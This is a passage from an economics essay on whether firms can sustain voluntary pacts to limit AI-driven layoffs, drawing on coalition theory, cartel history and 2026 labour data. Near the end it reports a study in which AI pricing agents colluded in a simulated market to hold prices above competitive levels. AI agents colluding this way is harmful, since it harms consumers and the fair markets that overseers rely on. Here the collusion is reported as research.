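Another weakness, which matters more for voluntary restraint, is the assumed value of λ, the share of workers' income that comes back to their own sector. A λ of one half is plausible only if the sector is very broad, perhaps all the shops and services in a region. People who write accounting software spend almost none of their pay on accounting software. If λ is 5%, the seven firms automate 69.5% of their tasks, while the jointly best share is 66.5%. The owners would gain almost nothing from a pledge to hold back, since most of the lost spending would have gone to restaurants, landlords and car dealers.

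Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others. They are probably right about the total damage. But if so, the firms best placed to make an agreement, those in one trade, would receive little of the benefit from it. An agreement that included every firm that benefits would have to cover most of the economy, and thousands of unrelated employers have no common body in which to negotiate.

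Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that threats of retaliation would do little good even if firms met repeatedly, and that an agreement covering only some firms closes only part of the gap.

### Employment in 2026

For the layoff trap to do real damage, AI has to remove wage income faster than people can replace it. In 2026, evidence of this is largely limited to people at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed ADP's payroll records for US employers and found no economy-wide displacement. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed work, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people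 use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

The pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remained when they left out technology firms and when they accounted for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, some of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it was larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the pattern.

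The 19% shortfall also doesn't mean that 19% of jobs were lost. Employment of these young people fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If 40% of them started in the more exposed occupations, total employment in the age group would have risen by about 1.6%. Many young people may have taken other jobs, in which case the effect on spending depends on what those jobs pay.

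The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that AI had affected the labour market mainly through hiring and entry. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting hired in jobs highly exposed to AI, while people lost or left jobs at about the same rate in exposed and unexposed occupations. The Logic reports that the difference in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019. The Bank's researchers did not attribute the whole change to AI.

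Statistics Canada is more sceptical. Its study of the period up to August 2026 found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen further in the second group. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, pointed to US tariffs, immigration and firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic. The two Canadian findings may not conflict, since the Bank used a baseline from before the pandemic and Statistics Canada started in 2022.

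National figures do not suggest a collapse in demand either. Canada added 24,000 jobs in November 2026 and its unemployment rate fell to 6.4%, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026). The Yale Budget Lab described the US labour market as stable in April, Fortune (2026) reported in May. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because few firms have adopted it on a large scale. It also notes that AI can increase demand for labour by making workers more productive.

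### Why the data cannot settle it yet

In a survey of euro-area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This weakens the claim that adopting AI means cutting jobs, but it is not much evidence against the layoff trap. The demand loss in the model falls equally on firms that automate and firms that don't, so comparing the two cannot reveal it. Heavy users of AI could be growing by taking customers from rivals, as happens in the model when AI is more productive than people. The firms' answers are also forecasts, and firms that are already growing may be the ones that can afford to invest in AI.

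The model also predicts weak effects while AI is hard to integrate. If k is 10 instead of 1, the seven firms automate 6.5% of their tasks, while the jointly best share is 3.5%. Each firm earns about $450,000 less than it would at the jointly best share, a loss of 0.3% of its $150 million in sales. That is too small to detect among the other things that affect profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that job losses so far are too small for the effect to show, and present the paper as a warning about the future.

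They suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, a distinctive sign of the trap. Ordinary models of competition predict that a cost-saving technology raises profits or leaves them unchanged, so a fall would be hard to explain without lost demand. They propose starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where AI is already replacing people. Layoffs are easy to measure in these industries, but lost sales are hard to find there because the workers spend most of their pay on other industries' products. A better test would be to check whether local shops lost sales after layoffs in a town or region that depends on one of these industries, including shops that had replaced nobody.

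## Can some firms hold back while others do not?

Pledges to limit automation rarely cover a whole trade. Some firms sign, while others keep automating as before and free ride on the signatories' restraint. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups with free riders often achieve nothing.

Olson's model is a competitive industry in which all the firms want a higher price, but each wants the others to make the cut in output that would raise it. He calls the higher price a collective good, meaning one that nobody in the group can feasibly be kept from enjoying. The effort will collapse if every firm stays out, but Olson argues that this doesn't give any one firm a reason to take part, because in a large group nobody notices one member's absence or reacts to it. He adds that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary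 contributions, despite the patriotism it can call on.

Small groups can do better than large ones, especially if one member is big. A firm will pay for the collective good alone if its share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose restraint costs $10 million and is worth $30 million to an industry. A firm with 40% of the benefit gets $12 million and goes ahead alone, while a firm with 20% gets $6 million and doesn't. The smaller firms then enjoy the result for nothing, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The big firm also restrains itself less than would be best for the group, because it counts only its own share of the benefit. Larger groups need either coercion or a selective incentive, a reward that goes only to those who contribute.

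### How many firms would stay in a pact?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a coalition to their model, a group of M firms that choose their automation together while the other firms act alone. Each member counts the sales that its layoffs cost all M members, so it automates a share of

(s − Mℓ/N)/k

Members still automate more than the share of tasks that would be best for all firms together. The excess is ℓ(1 − M/N)/k, where ℓ is the sales that the sector loses, k the difficulty of integrating AI, M the number of members and N the number of firms. It disappears only when every firm has joined.

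Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not work out which smaller pacts would last, but their profit formula is enough to do it. Let b = ℓ/N, the sales that each firm loses whenever any firm automates a task. In a pact of M firms, each member automates (M − 1)b/k less than it would alone. Compared with having no pact, the gains per task are

member: b²(M − 1)²/(2k)

outsider: b²M(M − 1)/k

An outsider always does better than a member, because it benefits from M cuts and makes none. A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a pact of M − 1 firms, and its gain is then b²(M − 1)(M − 2)/k. This is more than its gain as a member when M is above 3, and the same when M is 3. So no pact of more than three firms holds, however many firms the sector has.

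In the seven-firm example from the previous section, b is 0.05 and each firm starts with a wage bill of $100 million. The gains below are relative to having no pact, in millions of dollars a year.

| Firms in the pact | Members automate | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | A member that leaves gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
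| 4 | 50% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 45% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 40% | 3.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 35% | 4.5 | – | 7.5 |

If all seven firms join, each gains $4.5 million (0.045L in the model's units), but a firm that leaves gains $7.5 million. The others then have the same reason to leave, until only three remain. Those three bring the sector's average automation down from 65% to 61% and produce about a quarter of the profit that a full pact would. In a sector of 100 such firms, each member of a three-firm pact would gain about $2,450 a year, which would barely cover the legal fees for drafting the agreement.

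All of this assumes that firms that join a pact keep their promises. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, separates the incentive to stay out of an agreement from the incentive to join and then break its rules, and notes that models of coalition size include only the first. A pact could therefore pass the test above and still fail because its members cheat. Whether they cheat depends on detection and retaliation over time.

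### Cartels and climate treaties

Cartels have the same problem. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. In that industry, outsiders always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had already noticed it with mergers, whose promoters get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

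d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. With a finite number of firms there is always at least one cartel that passes both tests, because a firm that leaves pushes down the price it will itself receive. In their worked example, that cartel has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms, so it matters less and less as the industry grows.

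Economists later applied these tests to countries deciding whether to join a pollution treaty, which no world government can force them to do. The founding papers are Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, and Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. According to the review in Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, these papers found that typically only two or three countries would join without extra incentives.

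The three literatures share much of their mathematics, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the belief in small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas. The layoff model also has an exception to small coalitions when integrating AI costs nothing (k = 0). Suppose AI costs 72 cents for each dollar of wages, saving 28 cents. In the seven-firm sector, each automated task costs every firm 5 cents in sales. Five firms acting together would lose 25 cents per task, less than the saving, so they would automate everything. Six would lose 30 cents, so they would automate nothing.

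A pact of six is stable in that case. Each member loses $5 million because the seventh firm automates, but if any member left, the other five would automate too and everyone would lose $7 million. The seventh firm gains $23 million. If the cost of AI falls slightly to 69 cents, the pact needs all seven firms. Below 65 cents, the owners no longer have anything to gain from a pact.

### What will the others do if one firm leaves?

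The pact of six holds because a single departure destroys it. In the table, the remaining members carry on with slightly weaker restraint, so a firm loses little by leaving. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, describes a dispute among economists between the "small stable coalitions" and "grand stable coalition" theses. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a member leaves. Grabisch and colleagues explain that the optimistic side, which expects a grand coalition, assumes that any departure makes the whole agreement collapse.

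If that were true of the seven firms, a firm that left the full pact would lose its $4.5 million and gain nothing, so all seven would stay. But the threat is hard to believe, because once one firm had left, the other six would each gain $3.1 million by carrying on without it, and they would have to give that up to punish it.

A firm might instead think several steps ahead. A member considering leaving a five-firm pact would foresee that a pact of four would not last either, and that the next departure would leave a stable pact of three. As an outsider to that pact it would gain $1.5 million, less than the $2 million it gains now, so it stays. A member of a pact of six or seven would still leave, expecting the pact to settle at five. Farsighted firms could therefore bring the average down to about 51%, nearly half of the way from 65% to 35%. Mariotti and Ecchia (1997), in *The Stability of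 International Environmental Coalitions with Farsighted Countries*, likewise found scope for self-enforcing cooperation in a model with three countries. But each firm must know the others' costs well enough to predict who would leave next, which is difficult when AI is changing those costs every few months.

Negotiators can write the collapse into the agreement with a minimum-participation clause, under which nobody has to act until a certain number of parties have joined. If the seven firms set the number at seven, a firm that refuses to sign gets nothing instead of $7.5 million, so signing becomes its best choice. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause. In the model in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and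 Oreffice, 2009), countries choose the minimum themselves, and a coalition of that size forms that would not otherwise hold together.

I see three weaknesses in these clauses when firms use them. If six of the seven have signed, they have the same $3.1 million reason to waive the clause, and a firm that foresees this will wait. A minimum of seven also gives every firm a veto, including one that expects to profit from an industry in disarray. Finally, the clauses don't prevent cheating after firms join. Once the full pact is in force, a member that quietly goes back to automating 65% of its work earns $4.5 million more if the others don't find out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think they often wouldn't, because a firm's automation rate is internal and rivals can't verify it.

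### Asking less of each member

Firms can also make the pact less demanding. Suppose members make only a third of the cut that would maximise their joint profit. With all seven firms in the pact, each automates 55% of its work, instead of 35% under the full cut, and gains $2.5 million. If one left, the other six would raise automation to about 57% and the leaver would still gain $2.5 million, so it has no reason to leave. Each member makes the same ten-point cut as in the three-firm pact, but with seven members the total gain is $17.5 million instead of $7.5 million.

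*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) similarly finds that treaty coalitions can be large when their members cooperate only in part. This is probably the theory's most practical lesson for an industry with few firms, but it helps little in one with many. With 100 firms in the layoff model, the largest cut that a pact among all of them could require is 0.7 percentage points each.

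Several small pacts can also achieve more than a single pact. If six of the seven firms form two separate pacts of three, each member gains $2 million and the seventh firm $3 million, and still nobody gains by moving. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* makes a related case for negotiating only with the twenty or so largest emitters, even if the talks end in two or three competing treaties. Finus tested different treaty rules in a climate model with twelve world regions. With a single treaty open to everyone and no payments between members, no coalition was stable. When members could veto newcomers and several treaties could exist side by side, the best stable outcome cut emissions by 5.8%, against 4.6% with no cooperation and 21.4% at the global optimum. That closes only about a fourteenth of the gap between no cooperation and the optimum.

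### Large firms, side payments and members' benefits

So far all the firms have been the same size. If one firm has half of the sector's staff and sales and six equal firms share the rest, the large firm bears half of the sales lost through its own layoffs. Without any agreement, it automates 52.5% of its work, while each small firm automates 67%. The sector's average is 60%, slightly lower than three equal firms achieve with a pact. As with the big member of a group in Olson's theory, the large firm acts alone and the small firms benefit at its expense.

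The large firm would gain from a partner that also held back, but it will struggle to find one. If one small firm joined it and the two maximised their joint profit, the small firm would have to automate much less to protect the large firm's sales. The small firm would lose about $0.6 million a year, while the large firm would gain $1.6 million. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) show in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* that when countries differ only in population, at most two of them form a climate coalition, usually the largest two. Differences in costs and benefits can produce larger coalitions, but Grabisch and colleagues cite work in which the additional countries contribute little.

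The large firm could pay the small one to join, and both would come out ahead. Payments can also enlarge a pact of equals. Suppose three of the seven equal firms are bound to stay in. They could pay two more firms $1 million a year each to join and remain, and would still gain $1.3 million apiece, up from $0.5 million. This works only because the three can't leave. If they could, each would rather be outside the pact. Carraro and Siniscalco found the same for treaties. Payments funded by the members themselves can bring in more countries, even all of them, but only with some form of commitment. Firms would normally have to make that commitment in a contract that a court would uphold, so the pact would depend on legal enforcement.

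A benefit reserved for members avoids this difficulty. In the seven-firm example, a benefit worth $0.4 million a year to each member would be enough to hold a pact of four together, and holding all seven would take $3 million each, or 3% of their original wage bills. The benefit might be a label that customers pay extra for, a retraining scheme open only to members' staff, or access to contracts that a large buyer reserves for signatories. Finus gives NATO, the European Union and the World Trade Organization as examples of clubs that may be more stable because outsiders miss the benefits and members control who joins. A label works only as long as customers can tell members from non-members. Otherwise the whole trade gets credit for the restraint of a few, and the benefit becomes a collective good again.

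### When the work moves elsewhere

In the basic model, firms outside the pact benefit from it but do not offset its members' restraint, because how much an outsider automates does not depend on what members do. In practice, though, restraint can also shift automation to firms outside the pact. Economists call this leakage, a term they use mostly for factories moving to countries with weaker climate rules.

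One risk for a firm that holds back is losing customers to rivals that automate more. Suppose again that AI produces 20% more per task than a person, so that competing firms automate about 83% of their work. A firm that automates only 35% while its six rivals automate 83% has 8% less to sell than each of them. It loses about $9 million a year in sales to those rivals, in addition to the fall in demand that affects every firm. Its staff are then at risk, because a firm that is losing customers eventually needs fewer people, whether or not it has replaced any with AI. A developer that limits what its AI will do faces the same problem when the customers it turns away switch to a model without the limit.

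New firms can also end restraint, and they have no staff to lay off and no earlier promise to keep. A pact raises its members' profits, which makes the sector more attractive to new firms. In the layoff model with free integration, one entrant can end restraint even where no pact was necessary. Where the threshold N* is 2.5, as in the earlier example, two firms automate nothing, but if a third arrives, all three automate everything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this prospect can keep entrants out if the lower profits afterwards would not cover the cost of entering. The incumbents' market power then protects their workers' jobs.

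A firm can appear to keep its pledge by using contractors that automate the work. A member that automates 35% of its tasks, then sends a fifth of the remaining work to a supplier that has AI do all of it, has automated 48% in total. Its payroll would look the same if the supplier used people, so counting only the firm's employees would not reveal the extra automation.

The same thing can happen across borders. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that a tax on automation in one country could push adoption offshore, and suggest international coordination or a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches what domestic firms pay. Firms in a voluntary pact cannot impose such a charge, so the pact is likely to last longer in work that has to be done near the customer, such as nursing or building maintenance, than in software or call centres, where a foreign supplier can take over a contract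 within weeks.

Firms may refuse to hold back because they want a free ride or because they fear leakage, and the two motives call for different remedies. A firm that fears losing customers might hold back if its competitors' products carried an equivalent cost, whereas a firm that wants a free ride would need a penalty for staying out. One of the few attempts to tell these motives apart comes from climate policy. Schmidt and colleagues reasoned that if free riding explained weak climate policies, countries with larger populations would set higher carbon prices, since more of the benefit falls within their borders. They compared carbon prices across countries in 2020, controlling for income per head and projected climate damage among other things, and found no such effect. They conclude that other obstacles may matter more, including industry lobbying and worries about competitiveness and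 leakage. The test is indirect, and governments answer to voters in a way that firms don't.

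## When does fear of retaliation keep firms to their word?

The last section tested whether firms would join a pact and stay in it, assuming that members kept their promises. But a member of the full seven-firm pact could gain $4.5 million a year by secretly automating 65% of its work instead of 35%. The layoff model covers a single period, but real firms compete again the next year and can respond to what their rivals did. Game theorists call this a repeated game.

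### What a breach costs later

In the two-firm town, each firm makes $10 million a year if both hold back and $8 million if both automate, while a firm that automates alone makes $12 million. Suppose each firm holds back until the other breaks its word, and then automates for good. Punishing a breach this way is called a trigger strategy, and when the punishment is permanent, as it is here, it is called a grim trigger. If firm A breaks its promise, it makes $2 million more this year than it would have by holding back, and $2 million less in every later year.

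How much those losses matter to A depends on its discount factor δ, the weight it gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. A firm with a δ of 0.9 values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, which means it requires a return of about 11% a year.

Let C be the yearly profit from cooperating, D the profit from cheating while the others cooperate, and P the profit while they punish. A firm that always keeps its promise earns C every year, which is worth C/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns D once and P ever after, which is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays at least as well if

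δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight firms must give next period's profit for cooperation to hold. In the town, it is (12 − 10)/(12 − 8), or one half. If A's δ is 0.9, the later losses from cheating are worth $18 million today, nine times the gain.

This is an example of the folk theorem. If players are patient enough and expect to keep meeting, they can sustain a wide range of outcomes that are better for all of them than the punishment, with no outside enforcement. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, state it for price-fixing firms, which can in theory sustain any level of profit from zero up to the most they could earn jointly.

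The theorem shows that restraint is possible but does not predict that firms will achieve it. If each firm in the town expects the other to automate every year, automating is still its best reply, however patient it is. Repetition therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem, and promises that would not change what firms do if they met only once can help them settle on the better outcome.

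The firms also must not know when the pact will end. If both know that year ten is the last, nobody can punish a breach in year ten, so both automate then. A breach in year nine then carries no punishment either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end is less damaging because it only makes firms less patient. If a firm with a δ of 0.9 sees a 40% chance each year that a takeover or a new technology will end the pact, it should act as if its δ were 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

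### How long can a breach stay hidden?

If we measure the seven firms' profits relative to the competitive outcome, in which each automates 65% of its work, P is zero. Each firm earns $4.5 million more if all seven keep to 35%, so C is 0.045L in the model's units. A firm that cheats while the other six hold back earns $9 million more than in the competitive outcome, so D is 0.09L. The critical discount factor is (0.09 − 0.045)/0.09, again one half.

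The minimum discount factor that sustains restraint is one half for any number of firms. A firm that cheats still benefits from the others' restraint and avoids the cost of its own, which is half of that benefit when every firm makes the jointly best cut. In a price-fixing cartel, the minimum rises with the number of members, because a cheat that slightly undercuts the agreed price can take the whole market for a while, and that gain is larger relative to its share of the cartel's profit when more members split it. With equal firms, the textbook factor is one half for two members and 0.86 for seven.

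These sums assume that the others notice a breach within a year. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, define the discount factor by the real time that passes between one period and the next, so slow discovery has the same effect as impatience. If the detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment the other parties learn of it, is T years, the cheat earns D for T years before the punishment starts. The condition for the seven firms becomes

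δ^T ≥ 1/2

The pact survives a lag in detection of up to 6.6 years with a δ of 0.9, but only about 1.1 years with a δ of 0.54. In the second case, even a yearly audit could be too slow. If a firm broke the pact in January and the auditors reported three months after the end of the year, the other firms would learn of it after 15 months.

A less demanding pact can survive longer delays in discovering a breach. If the seven firms make only a third of the full cut, as in the pact at 55% in the previous section, each gains $2.5 million and the critical factor falls to one sixth. The pact could then hold even among firms with a δ of 0.54 that took 2.9 years to discover a breach.

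### Cheaper AI weakens the threat

Retaliation works by taking away profit that firms gain from mutual restraint. In the town, each firm makes $10 million a year when both hold back, and the critical factor was one half when AI cost $4 million a year. If the cost falls to $3 million, a lone automator makes $13 million and each firm makes $9 million when both automate, so the critical factor rises to (13 − 10)/(13 − 9), or 0.75. At a cost of $2 million, each firm still makes $10 million when both automate. Retaliation then takes nothing away, and the critical factor is 1, which no firm that discounts the future can meet.

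The same thing happens to the seven firms if integrating AI costs nothing. If all of them hold back, they automate nothing. A cheat automates everything and gains s − ℓ/N per task, where s is the saving, ℓ the sales that the sector loses and N the number of firms. Once everyone automates, each firm loses ℓ − s per task compared with full restraint. The critical factor is

(s − ℓ/N)/(ℓ(1 − 1/N))

As before, ℓ is 0.35 and each firm's wage bill is $100 million. The table's last column gives the longest detection lag the pact survives if δ is 0.9.

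| AI cost per dollar of wages | Cheat gains per year | Each firm loses per year once all automate | Critical factor | Longest lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 cents | $15m | $15m | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 75 cents | $20m | $10m | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 70 cents | $25m | $5m | 0.83 | 1.7 years |
| 68 cents | $27m | $3m | 0.90 | 1 year |
| 66 cents | $29m | $1m | 0.97 | 4 months |
| 65 cents | $30m | 0 | 1.00 | none |

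Asking members for a smaller cut doesn't help here. With free integration, it reduces the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion, so the critical factor doesn't change.

The table uses a constant price for AI, but firms that expect the price to fall will break the pact sooner. At a constant 70 cents, a firm that cheats and is caught after a year gains $25 million, then loses $5 million every year after that. With a δ of 0.9, those losses are worth $45 million today. But if the price falls by one cent a year, the later losses are $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million, after which all the firms would want to automate anyway. These losses total $10 million, well below the gain, so each firm does better by cheating immediately, even though the price at which restraint stops benefiting them is five years away.

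Costly integration protects the pact from this. When integration is as hard as in the main seven-firm example (k = 1), the critical factor stays at one half however cheap AI becomes, because competing firms never automate everything. The pact weakens if integration gets easier. With AI at 30 cents, the critical factor rises to 0.75 when k is 0.5 and to 1 when k is 0.35, the point at which the firms would jointly choose to automate everything.

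If AI produces 20% more per task than people do, the critical factor rises only from 0.50 to about 0.54. A firm that breaks its word gains much more, because it also takes customers from its rivals. But retaliation also hurts more, because the competitive outcome is much worse for everyone.

### Four reasons to doubt agreements between firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why firms will not reach a sector-wide agreement: each member gains by cheating, the harm is spread thinly, rivals cannot see how much a firm automates, and automation is hard to reverse.

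Automating is a dominant strategy when nothing a firm does today affects what its rivals do tomorrow. In a repeated game, rivals can respond, so a firm weighs the gain from cheating against the loss from retaliation. A patient firm may then prefer to keep its word, as the seven firms do whenever δ^T is at least one half.

The objection about thinly spread harm is stronger, especially when there are many firms. When one of the seven firms cheats, each of the others loses $1.5 million a year in sales, about 1% of its revenue. Ending the pact to punish the cheat would cost each of them the $4.5 million a year that the pact is worth to it. In a sector of 100 such firms, a breach costs each rival only about $120,000, while the pact is worth $6 million a year to each. The firms would be tempted to forgive the cheat, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little to fear. So although the critical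 factor is one half for any number of firms, the threat to end the pact is much more believable among seven firms than among a hundred.

Rivals may be unable to verify how much a firm automates, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax authority could estimate it by compelling firms to hand over payroll and procurement records. A pact could ask its members to show the same records to an auditor. Price-fixing cartels have done something similar without legal power to compel disclosure. Members of a European insulated-pipe cartel had their auditors certify yearly sales, then exchanged the certificates. Cartonboard makers sent their production and sales figures to a Swiss company, Fides, which returned the totals. Of the 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's later study, 80% exchanged information of this kind.

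But sales are easier to audit than automation. An auditor can count tonnes of cardboard, but the share of tasks done by AI depends on what counts as a task, and a firm can move the work to a supplier. A later section discusses whether anyone can monitor the pledges companies have made about AI and jobs.

Irreversibility is a harder objection to answer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that much of the cost of automating is sunk, so punishment "cannot undo a deviation", and that a firm that waits while its rivals automate loses market share. But retaliation can deter a breach without undoing it, because rivals that automate in reply take away the sales that made cheating profitable. Irreversibility even makes the grim trigger more believable, because firms that have dismissed their staff can't easily agree to return to restraint.

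Retaliation takes time, and the firms may be unable to return to restraint afterwards. If rivals need six months to notice a breach and another year to get their own AI working, they retaliate after 18 months. That delay is too long to deter the seven firms from cheating if their δ is 0.54, and nearly too long in the free-integration case at 70 cents even with a δ of 0.9. A firm could shorten the delay by keeping a tested system ready, but its rivals might take this as a sign that it was about to cheat.

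Ford and Klarna brought people back after AI did worse than they had expected. But if firms abandoned their restraint and the AI worked well, each firm would have to rehire at a loss to restore restraint, and trust the others to do the same.

### Mistaking a bad year for a breach

If firms cannot see each other's choices, they have to infer them from their own sales. Sales also fall for other reasons, and a 1% drop is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad year. George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret cheating makes cartels fundamentally unstable. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can police itself even when demand is uncertain. In their account, as Levenstein and Suslow explain it, firms cut prices whenever the market looks bad enough, although they can't tell whether anyone has cheated, and later return to the higher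 price. These price wars can help a cartel survive, because cheating would be safe if firms always gave each other the benefit of the doubt.

Temporary retaliation works for prices because firms can raise them again. Price wars that shipping cartels fought against new entrants typically lasted about three months, according to a study that Levenstein and Suslow describe. A firm that has laid off a third of its staff cannot end the punishment after three months, so a false alarm may permanently end a pact on automation. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that an ordinary slump looks like a breach and sets off permanent retaliation. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the full pact is worth $45 million to each of the seven firms without false alarms and about $24 million with them. The firms are still patient enough to keep their promises, but the pact would last ten years on average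 even if nobody ever broke it.

Firms could punish less often by ignoring small drops in sales, but they would then miss small breaches. Better information would reduce both mistaken punishments and missed breaches. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels preferred to invest in monitoring rather than rely on price wars.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that the temptation to break a pact is often greater when demand is high, because a cheater can take more sales now and will be punished later, when demand is likely to be closer to normal. A cartel that anticipates this lowers its price in a boom to make cheating less profitable.

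In the basic layoff model, a boom does not change the temptation to cheat, because extra sales reach every firm whether or not it automates. If AI produces 20% more per task, a firm that cheats also takes customers from its rivals, and each customer is worth more in a boom. But a 10% rise in the sector's sales adds only about 4% to what a firm at 35% automation gains from automating one more task. The launch of a much cheaper AI model would be a bigger test. Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning suggests temporarily loosening the limits when that happens, which would preserve some restraint where a rigid limit might preserve none.

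### How long do real cartels last?

Price-fixing cartels are the best available evidence on whether firms keep profitable promises that no court will enforce. Cartels were legal in much of the world before the Second World War, but even where they were legal, members of international cartels generally assumed that their contracts were unenforceable.

In the research that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed in 2006, the average cartel lasted about five years. Many collapsed within a year, while many others lasted between five and ten years, or even for decades. In their later study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990, the average was 8.1 years. Nobody knows how typical these convicted cartels are, since most published estimates, according to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, are that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels.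 Some cartels also kept meeting long after they had stopped affecting prices.

These figures suggest that agreements without enforcement need not fail at once. Cheating was common in the later sample, but Levenstein and Suslow name it as the main cause of collapse for only six of the 81 cartels. Almost 80% ended when competition authorities intervened, sometimes because a member confessed once the cartel was no longer profitable. In the case studies in their earlier review, cartels most often broke down because new firms entered the market. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel ended the following year.

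Impatience matters, as the formula predicts, but the patience of the weakest member matters most. A breakup was significantly more likely when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Market interest rates had no measurable effect on how long the 81 cartels lasted, and the number of members made no difference to the likelihood of a breakup. One heavily indebted firm might therefore endanger a pact on automation, even if the other members could wait for years.

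Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a similar effect of unequal patience among AI agents that set prices. They told the agents to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons. Two patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, but a patient agent and an impatient one settled on prices only 10% above it. The figure was 7% when one agent could see less of its rival's past prices than the other, and 3% in groups of five patient agents. These were AI models in a simulated market, so the results are better evidence about the logic of the game than about how executives behave.

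Only 19% of the 81 real cartels punished members, and those were more likely to fall apart on their own. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". But punishment may be a symptom of a quarrel rather than its cause, and members of almost every cartel faced the threat of it. Cartels that had agreed beforehand how to compensate members were less likely to break up. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others.

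Firms in a pact on automation could copy this. A member that went over its limit might pay the others for the sales its layoffs cost them, so the pact could survive a breach without anyone dismissing more staff. With seven firms, the cheat would pay each of the other six $1.5 million a year, or $9 million in total. That is twice what it gains from the breach, so a firm that expected to have to pay would not cheat. But no court would collect the money, and the cheat would pay only if its place in the pact were worth more to it than the payment.

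## Did employers who promised to hold wages and jobs keep their word?

Employers have sometimes promised restraint in public, where workers and newspapers could compare the promise with what the firms did next, whereas price-fixing cartels hide their agreements and outsiders usually learn the terms only from a court case. Large numbers of American firms made public promises about wages and jobs in 1929, in 1933, and in 2019 and 2020. None of these promises concerned AI, but firms had the same incentive to break them as in the layoff model, because a firm that did so could cut its own costs while the others' costs stayed high.

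### Hoover's truce

On 21 November 1929, after the October stock market crash, President Herbert Hoover met executives from 23 large companies at the White House, including U.S. Steel, General Motors and Ford, and asked them not to cut wages. They authorised him to announce that they would "not initiate any movement for wage reduction". He met union leaders that afternoon, and they agreed to drop their demands for higher pay. The press called the bargain Hoover's Truce. On 5 December Hoover made the same request to more than 400 executives and heads of trade associations, who set up a committee of 140 to coordinate the effort across industries. The effort worked for almost a year and a half.

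The executives said that steady wages would maintain the country's "consuming power". This idea had spread through American business in the 1920s, after the wage cuts of the 1920–21 slump had caused great hardship. The argument relies on the same demand externality, with pay cuts in place of layoffs, and Rose (2010) points out in *Hoover's Truce* that it has the same free-rider problem. A firm that paid 1% of the country's wages and cut them by 10% would lower the country's total pay by only 0.1%.

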